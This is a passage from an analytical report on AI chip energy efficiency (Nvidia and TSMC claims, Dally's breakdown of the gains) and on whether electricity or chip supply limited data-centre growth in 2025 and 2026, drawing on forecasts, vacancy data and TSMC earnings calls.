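Faster memory, quicker links between processors and better software supply part of it. The chosen speed probably supplies much of the rest. The factor of 30 applies when each user receives 160 tokens per second, and to answer people that quickly a rack has to serve them in small batches. An older rack close to its limit can then handle very few users. Suppose two racks draw the same power:

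| Speed for each user | Old rack | New rack | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens per second | 640 users | 1,280 users | 2× |
| 160 tokens per second | 10 users | 300 users | 30× |

Both rows would apply to the same racks. A company selling fast coding agents would care about the second row, while one that summarises documents overnight would see a gain closer to the first row.

The comparison between Blackwell Ultra and the older H200 changes even more things at once. Nvidia found that Blackwell Ultra produced up to 15 times as many tokens per megawatt on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, and about 80 times as many on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. The newer system was a rack of 72 linked processors, and the older one was a server with eight. Even at four bits each, Kimi K3's weights fill 1.4 terabytes, but eight H200s have about 1.1 terabytes of memory, so the owner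 would have to split the model across servers with slower links between them. DeepSeek's weights take up 0.8 terabytes and fit on one server, which probably explains much of the gap between 15 and 80.

The same chip can perform much better in a larger system. Wing cites a SemiAnalysis test in which a B200 produced 4.4 times as many tokens per second in a 72-processor rack as in an eight-processor server.

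TechBriefly's *Nvidia reports 50x throughput gain for Blackwell Ultra in agentic AI push* (2026) explains that the earlier 50x figure came from multiplying a tenfold gain in tokens per second for each user by a fivefold gain in tokens per second per megawatt. The fivefold gain is the relevant one for an owner short of electricity.

Software updates can also improve older chips, which reduces the gain from replacing them. In July CoreWeave, which rents out AI processors, measured ten times as many tokens per megawatt on Vera Rubin as on the first Blackwell racks, according to NVIDIA. But SiliconANGLE reported that CoreWeave had also raised the output of those Blackwell racks more than fourfold in three months by applying software improvements made for Rubin. If the tenfold figure compares Rubin with Blackwell racks running the older software, replacing updated racks would bring only about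 a 2.5-fold gain.

### TSMC's tenfold aim

In September 2025, TSMC told a Silicon Valley conference that it hoped to make AI chips about ten times as energy-efficient, according to The Star's *TSMC, chip design software firms tap AI* (2025), a Reuters report. The gain would come from chiplets (small dies made with different processes and joined in one package) and from AI software that helps engineers design them.

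Neither that report nor the summary in Taiwan News gives a baseline or a date. Both mention Nvidia servers that draw 1,200 watts, but only as background. By Ostrovsky's figure for household use, 1,200 watts is the consumption of one American home, not 1,000 as The Star states.

A TSMC article about its design forum, apparently the same event, lists efficiency gains for individual parts but not for a whole chip. Making the bottom layer of a memory stack with TSMC's logic processes improves efficiency by 1.5 to 2 times. Mounting optics very close to the processor improves it by 5 to 10 times, more than the doubling TSMC gives for the first version of these optics.

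The parts don't add up to ten. Take Rubin's 2,300 watts, of which memory might use 20 per cent, and add 150 watts for plug-in optical modules. Now apply TSMC's best figure to each part, including a 30 per cent saving on the processor from a new process:

| Part | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | 1,840 W | 1,288 W |
| Memory | 460 W | 230 W |
| Optical links | 150 W | 15 W |
| Total | 2,450 W | 1,533 W |

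The whole system becomes 1.6 times as efficient, and that estimate is high because the memory figure applies only to the bottom layer of each stack. To reach a tenfold gain, designers and programmers would have to supply the remaining factor of six. With new processes alone, a tenfold gain would take more than six generations, or at least 13 years.

Nvidia says its network switches with co-packaged optics, which use TSMC's technology, are now in volume production and need a fifth of the power of plug-in modules. TSMC also said in 2025 that AI design tools had outperformed its engineers on some tasks, finding in minutes solutions that would have taken people days. It did not report any energy savings for those designs, and neither TSMC nor a customer has published a tenfold efficiency gain for a complete processor.

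### How far the contributions can be separated

TSMC can reply well to Dally's breakdown, first by pointing to the limits of shorter numbers. According to Epoch AI's overview, there is little or no room below the 4-bit formats now in use. Dally thinks chips can go well below four bits, but he conceded that the next step will be harder than the earlier ones. The last step already brought a smaller gain, since Blackwell does only twice as much work with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. If 2-bit numbers worked and brought another doubling, designers would gain as much as from two new processes. After that, only one more halving would be left, to a single bit.

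Dally also measured the contribution of new processes by performance per watt, which leaves out the extra transistors they provide. Kepler had 7.1 billion transistors on one die, while each Blackwell die has 104 billion, about 15 times as many. Without the extra transistors, chips would have had far less room for matrix units and on-chip memory. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, written for Epoch AI, Rahman credits higher transistor counts and better manufacturing alongside specialised design.

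The most efficient designs often need the most silicon. An experimental Nvidia chip made with TSMC's 5-nanometre process reached 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, many times what a B200 achieves. It did so at its lowest voltage, 0.46 volts, where its clock presumably ran at 152 megahertz, the slowest speed listed. The chip's top speed was 1,760 megahertz, so matching its top-speed output at 0.46 volts would take almost 12 times as many circuits, which only a denser process makes affordable.

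When two improvements depend on each other, no calculation can divide the credit between them fairly. Suppose a new process alone makes a chip 1.4 times as efficient, and a new design alone makes it 1.5 times as efficient because only a few of the design's matrix units fit on a chip made with the old process. Together they make the chip four times as efficient. An engineer would credit the process with a factor of 1.4 if they counted it first, but about 2.7 (4 ÷ 1.5) if they counted it after the design.

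Nvidia could add so many transistors to Rubin, for example, and run them faster only because each switching event took less energy than in Blackwell Ultra. Each transistor still draws about as much power as one of Blackwell Ultra's, which makes the gain in work per watt look like the result of design alone.

Some comparisons isolate one cause of efficiency gains. Keeping the chip and the model the same isolates the effect of software, and Nvidia's three 16-nanometre chips show how much design could improve efficiency on nearly the same manufacturing process. TSMC can measure the effect of the process by making the same ARM core on two different processes. On this evidence, most of the efficiency gain since 2012 came from factors other than the manufacturing process, as did nearly all of the recent fall in energy per prompt. The process has mattered much more for arithmetic at a fixed number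 of bits, where it directly supplied about half of the gain from the A100 to the B200.

Dally expects manufacturing's share of efficiency gains to keep shrinking. "We're seeing diminishing returns from semiconductor scaling itself," he said, quoted in NUS School of Computing's *NUS hosts NVIDIA Chief Scientist William Dally for Distinguished Speakers Series* (2026). His employer sells designs, while Zhang's sells manufacturing. The figures for Blackwell give some reason to doubt his forecast, because matrix units and skipping zeros no longer add to the total gain, and numbers can be halved in length at most twice more. A designer planning a chip for 2029 can still hope for better software and models, but has fewer large savings left in the arithmetic. That gives the designer more reason than in 2017 to ask TSMC for transistors that use less energy.

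## Which ran short in 2025 and 2026, electricity or chips

Designers may want efficient transistors whether electricity or chips are scarce, so their requests to TSMC can't show which of the two has held AI back. Unused chips and unused buildings are better evidence. If electricity was the limit in 2025 and 2026, finished processors should have sat in storage for lack of sites that could power them, whereas a chip shortage should have left powered data halls without processors.

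A shortage of electricity or chips can be real without leaving a large stock of the other unused. An owner who learns that a data center will open six months late can order the processors for a later date or send them to another site. A data center also needs permits, chillers, builders and a tenant who can pay, so processors in storage would point to a shortage of usable sites, and electricity might not be the reason.

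### What each measure can show

| Measure | If usable sites are scarce | If chips are scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Processors in storage | rise | fall |
| Powered halls without processors | fall | rise |
| Rent for an empty powered hall | rises | falls or stays level |
| Delivery time for a new processor | falls or stays level | rises |
| Hourly rent for a running processor | rises | rises |
| Late building projects | rise | may rise too |

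The hourly price of renting a processor doesn't show whether electricity or chips ran short, because it covers both, and a shortage of either raises it.

Counts of late data centres don't show on their own that a lack of sites limits AI computing. Suppose developers plan to open 21 gigawatts of data centres in a year and open only 15. Sites are the limit only if the industry has chips for more than 15 gigawatts. If it has chips for 13, then 2 gigawatts of powered space stand empty, even though more than a quarter of the planned capacity is late. Owners who can't get chips may also slow construction, which makes a chip shortage look like a construction problem.

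### Where the "half" figure came from

During 2026 many news outlets reported that half of the year's new data centres would open late or never. Much of this coverage goes back to Sightline Climate, a data company that published its first outlook on 24 February. Its *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) estimated that 30 to 50 per cent of the capacity announced for 2026 was unlikely to come online that year.

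Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* gives the underlying numbers. Developers around the world had announced 140 large projects for 2026, totalling at least 16 gigawatts. Only 5 gigawatts were under construction, mostly in the United States, and a quarter of the projects had not disclosed where their power would come from. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) adds that up to 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction and that building typically takes 12 to 18 months. At that pace, all 11 gigawatts, or 69 per cent of the total, should have missed the deadline, because only ten months of the year were left. Sightline's estimate was lower, so it must have expected some developers to build unusually fast.

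Even so, Sightline forecast rapid growth. If 50 to 70 per cent of the 16 gigawatts arrived on time, 8 to 11 gigawatts would open in 2026, compared with nearly 6 in 2025. The 2025 total was a record, although 26 per cent of that year's 110 projects were late.

The forecast became more alarming as other outlets repeated it. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traces the change to a Bloomberg article of 1 April about America's dependence on Chinese electrical parts. The article used Sightline's data, and within days other outlets were writing that half of the data centres were cancelled. TechSpot applied Sightline's worldwide figures to the United States and changed "delayed" to "delayed or canceled". Sightline had counted nine cancellations and was tracking 777 projects.

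Knuhtsen and colleagues, who write for SemiAnalysis, which sells a rival dataset, are scathing about Sightline's. They say the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction in the United States. Two other counts suggest that they are right about the gap in Sightline's data. The investment bank Jefferies found that 12 of the 24 gigawatts planned for the United States in 2026 were under construction, according to a second-hand report, WireByte's *US Datacenter Capacity Delays Raise Concerns* (2026). SynMax, which sells analysis of satellite images, expects 14 to 16 gigawatts to open there in 2026. Its *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers* compares this with a forecast of 21 gigawatts that it attributes to SemiAnalysis and another data firm.

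| Dataset | Area | Due in 2026 | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline, February | world | 16 GW | 5 GW under construction |
| Sightline, as used by Bloomberg in April | United States | 12 GW | 5 GW under construction |
| Jefferies, June | United States | 24 GW | 12 GW under construction |
| SynMax | United States | 21 GW (forecast by others) | 14–16 GW expected to open |

SynMax thus expects the United States alone to open about as much as Sightline thought the whole world had planned. Sightline probably missed many ordinary projects and counted the heavily publicised ones, which are more likely to be late. Jefferies also blamed part of the shortfall on double-counting of planned capacity.

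SemiAnalysis's own forecast may still be too high. Knuhtsen and colleagues defend it by noting that over six months they changed their end-of-2026 figure by only about 1 per cent for sites that the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5 per cent for rented ones. But small revisions don't show that the forecast is accurate. SynMax objects that developers had not yet cleared the land for about 2 of the 21 gigawatts, and that several more gigawatts would have to open sooner than such projects usually do.

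Other forecasts also give a figure of about half. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecasts that 50 to 60 per cent of the capacity due in the next one to two years will arrive on time. Denning (2026), in *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance*, cites an estimate by the analytics firm Currence that perhaps half of the projects due in 2026 will be late. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forecasters may all have started from the same optimistic announcements. Announcing a project costs little, and in April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts, almost five times the state's record demand.

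### Why particular sites were late

SynMax says that projects already under construction are on schedule and that most delays come before anyone clears the land. This seems to conflict with Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40 percent of AI data center*, which used SynMax's own images in April to report that about 40 per cent of construction sites might be more than three months late. The companies building them denied it. The two accounts may differ because a site can progress at a normal speed and still miss an unrealistic date its owner announced.

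Local opposition accounts for many of the delays before construction. Denning cites Data Center Watch's count of 75 projects, worth an estimated $130 billion, that were blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. The opposition is partly about power, because one of residents' main complaints is that their electricity bills will rise. But a new power station would not satisfy people who object to noise, water use or the loss of farmland.

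Power projects can also run short of money. In late 2025, the first prospective tenant of Fermi's planned gas and nuclear site in West Texas pulled out of a $150 million deal to help pay for construction, The Information reported.

Knuhtsen and colleagues describe three delays in detail, and only one of them was mainly about energy.

The first was in New Jersey, where the developer DataOne was building for the cloud company Nebius. DataOne aimed to have 100 megawatts ready by the end of 2025, but about 25 were running by mid-December. Suppliers had delivered equipment late, and installing the cooling and electrical systems took far longer than putting up the shell. Satellite images from that month show workers still installing the chillers for the next 25 megawatts.

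Core Scientific had promised another cloud company, CoreWeave, 250 megawatts by the end of 2025, partly at a site in Denton, Texas. It blamed the delay on permits, bad weather, construction problems and the need to redesign its infrastructure after changes to Nvidia's first Blackwell racks. Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that an exploding transformer added to the delay. The redesign makes the delay hard to classify as a power problem or a chip problem, because a change to the chip racks held up construction.

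The third site, in New Mexico, is a clear case of electricity holding up a data centre. Oracle plans to power it entirely with on-site gas generators. The developer split the generators into two groups, each of which would emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for stricter rules. State officials calculated that the groups could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In April 2026 Oracle gave up on turbines and applied to use fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. But fuel cells also need gas, and the only planned pipeline had lost its route across state land in March. In May the federal regulator opened a full review.

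Oracle told investors in June that the site would be ready for its customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect it to be ready in 2029. Oracle could afford cleaner equipment, but it still had no permission to bring in the fuel. This is a counterexample to the argument that a rich company can always buy power. Such cases may be rare, since Knuhtsen and colleagues say opposition seldom stops a well-funded project that is already under way.

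None of the three cases involved a known stock of finished processors. Microsoft's Satya Nadella came closest to describing one in autumn 2025, when he said he lacked powered buildings to put chips in. Vaughan, writing in The Information around the same time, mentioned idle chips as a risk but gave no example.

### What companies pay for early power

Manufacturers of transformers and switches ration output mainly by queue. Several of the largest, including GE Vernova and Hitachi Energy, have sold their main products three to four years ahead. Buyers pay a deposit to hold a place, and Knuhtsen and colleagues have heard that 10 to 15 per cent is now standard for on-site power systems.

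That is cheap for an AI company. The on-site generators for the one-gigawatt data centre in the earlier example cost $3.75 billion, so the deposit would be $375–560 million. Paying it three years early at 8 per cent interest costs roughly $100–150 million, well under 1 per cent of the data centre's cost. Smaller developers may not have the cash, and Knuhtsen and colleagues say that deposits push them out of the queue. A low price for a place in the queue therefore doesn't prove that the equipment is plentiful.

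Some companies are paying for their own power stations instead. An architect of such systems told Vaughan that as much as 4 gigawatts of private power got under way in 2025 and that he knew of 10 gigawatts due to start in 2026. Sightline found that only 3 per cent of the data centres due in 2026 would use on-site power alone. These figures can both be true because the plans for many of the largest projects combine on-site generators with a grid connection.

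Suppliers' profits are another rough measure of scarcity. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the margins of Vertiv and Schneider, which make electrical equipment for data centres, at above 20 per cent and attribute them to the shortage. TSMC's operating margin was 58.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, but it has little competition, so its margin would probably be high without a shortage. Memory is the better comparison because three companies compete to sell it. Wei said he envied the 86 per cent gross margin of one of them, which is hard to explain unless memory was very scarce. On this evidence, the shortage of memory was worse than the shortage of electrical equipment in 2026, though the margins are of different kinds and come from very different businesses.

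### Whether powered halls stood empty

Only 1 per cent of data centre space in North America was vacant in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the property company JLL reported in CRE Daily's *Data Center Demand Doubles as Frontier Markets Surge*. Tenants took up a record 25 gigawatts in those six months, twice as much as a year earlier. That is more than SynMax or SemiAnalysis expects to open in the United States in the whole year, so much of it must still be unbuilt. JLL's *Data center demand exceeds expectations as H1 2026 absorption hits record* says that tenants are signing leases for buildings due in 2028.

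The same problem affects a figure from Jefferies. New Kerala's *AI Data Center Demand Outstrips Supply Despite Record Hyperscaler Spending* (2026) reports that Jefferies compared 8.9 gigawatts in operation with demand for 21.1 gigawatts in 2025. The 8.9 gigawatts must be new capacity, since the world's data centres had far more than that in total. If demand includes leases for later years, part of the 12-gigawatt gap is the normal wait between signing a lease and moving in.

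Low vacancy shows that a newcomer would struggle to find a powered hall, but not that leased halls are full of processors. A company that expects its chips in six months has good reason to keep paying rent until then, and JLL would count its empty hall as occupied. In Austin and San Antonio, developers completed 1.7 gigawatts in the first half of 2026 and tenants took up 796 megawatts. The remaining 900 or so megawatts may have been empty, or tenants may have signed for that space before 2026.

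Some lease terms hint that the companies accepting them worried more about losing access to power than about waiting for chips. Rents rose in Atlanta for every size of tenant, and some landlords now require tenants to pay for a minimum amount of power or lose it, according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*, a summary of another property company's survey. A tenant would be reckless to accept that condition without a reasonably firm delivery date for its processors.

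### How TSMC checks that its chips have somewhere to go

TSMC could lose a lot of money if it misjudged which shortage was worse. On TSMC's July 2026 earnings call, JPMorgan analyst Gokul Hariharan asked Wei how the company accounted for data centre delays, since it would not want finished chips to sit waiting. Wei replied that TSMC was checking the buildings, their locations, the demand and the racks, so that its chips "will not be put in inventory", according to TSMC's transcript.

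In October, Wei told investors that TSMC had sent its own teams to check construction and power supply at American data centres, according to a Chinese transcript published by Wallstreetcn. He said the results were good and the cloud companies were well prepared. United Daily News adds that TSMC took the findings into account and still concluded that demand exceeded supply. Hargreaves Lansdown's *TSMC (Q3 Results)*, a note for investors, reports the same checks and says TSMC had seen nothing to make it slow down.

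TSMC has good reason to inspect the sites itself. Oracle's date for New Mexico, for example, may be two years too early. New factories take years to build, and TSMC needs to know whether its customers will have electricity when those factories open. The checks therefore don't imply that TSMC already thought power was the tighter limit.

Wei had the same incentive as in January to reassure investors, but TSMC would bear much of the loss if its customers could not use the chips. Its teams probably looked mainly at the largest cloud companies, whose projects are the least likely to be late. The results are weaker evidence about the newer developers that Sightline and SemiAnalysis both single out for delays.

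TSMC's accounts show no sign of chips piling up at the company. Its days of inventory rose by 7 to 87 in the second quarter of 2026, which it attributed to starting N2 production, then fell to 82 in the third as it shipped more wafers. Customers paid in about 28 days. Chips could still be piling up at Nvidia or cloud companies, since TSMC's inventory doesn't include processors they have already bought.

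### Different limits in different places

Throughout the first half of 2026, developers in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, were short of land and permits as well as power. Less than 1 per cent of the market's nearly 7 gigawatts of capacity was vacant, so it would have been hard to find room for extra processors.

Developers responded by building elsewhere. Newer markets such as Texas, Ohio and Louisiana, which JLL calls frontier markets, now have 77 per cent of the capacity under construction in North America. Goldman Sachs expects new data centres to put much less strain on the grids of Texas and Georgia than on those of the Mid-Atlantic states. But being in Texas doesn't guarantee enough power. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, the grid could supply only eight buildings. Companies that could move their work to another state had more room to expand in the American market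 as a whole than in Northern Virginia.

For Microsoft and Amazon, power was probably the tighter limit in 2025, when both complained about it publicly. By January 2026, at least one large cloud company was telling Wei that a lack of chips was holding it back. In October, TSMC's inspectors found sites ready while TSMC still could not fill its orders. So chips were probably the tighter limit for the biggest American cloud companies in the second half of 2026. This conclusion relies heavily on TSMC's own statements, although the price of memory also supports it. For smaller developers, the limit could be something other than power or chips. Late equipment and slow installation delayed DataOne's site in 2025, and more chips would not have opened it sooner.

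China's position is different because export controls restrict its access to advanced chips and to the machines that make them. Chips can be scarce there even when TSMC has spare capacity and electricity is plentiful. A Chinese company in that position would gain little from saving electricity, so it could sensibly run a larger number of less efficient processors. An American company already using all the power its grid connection can supply would waste scarce electricity by doing the same.
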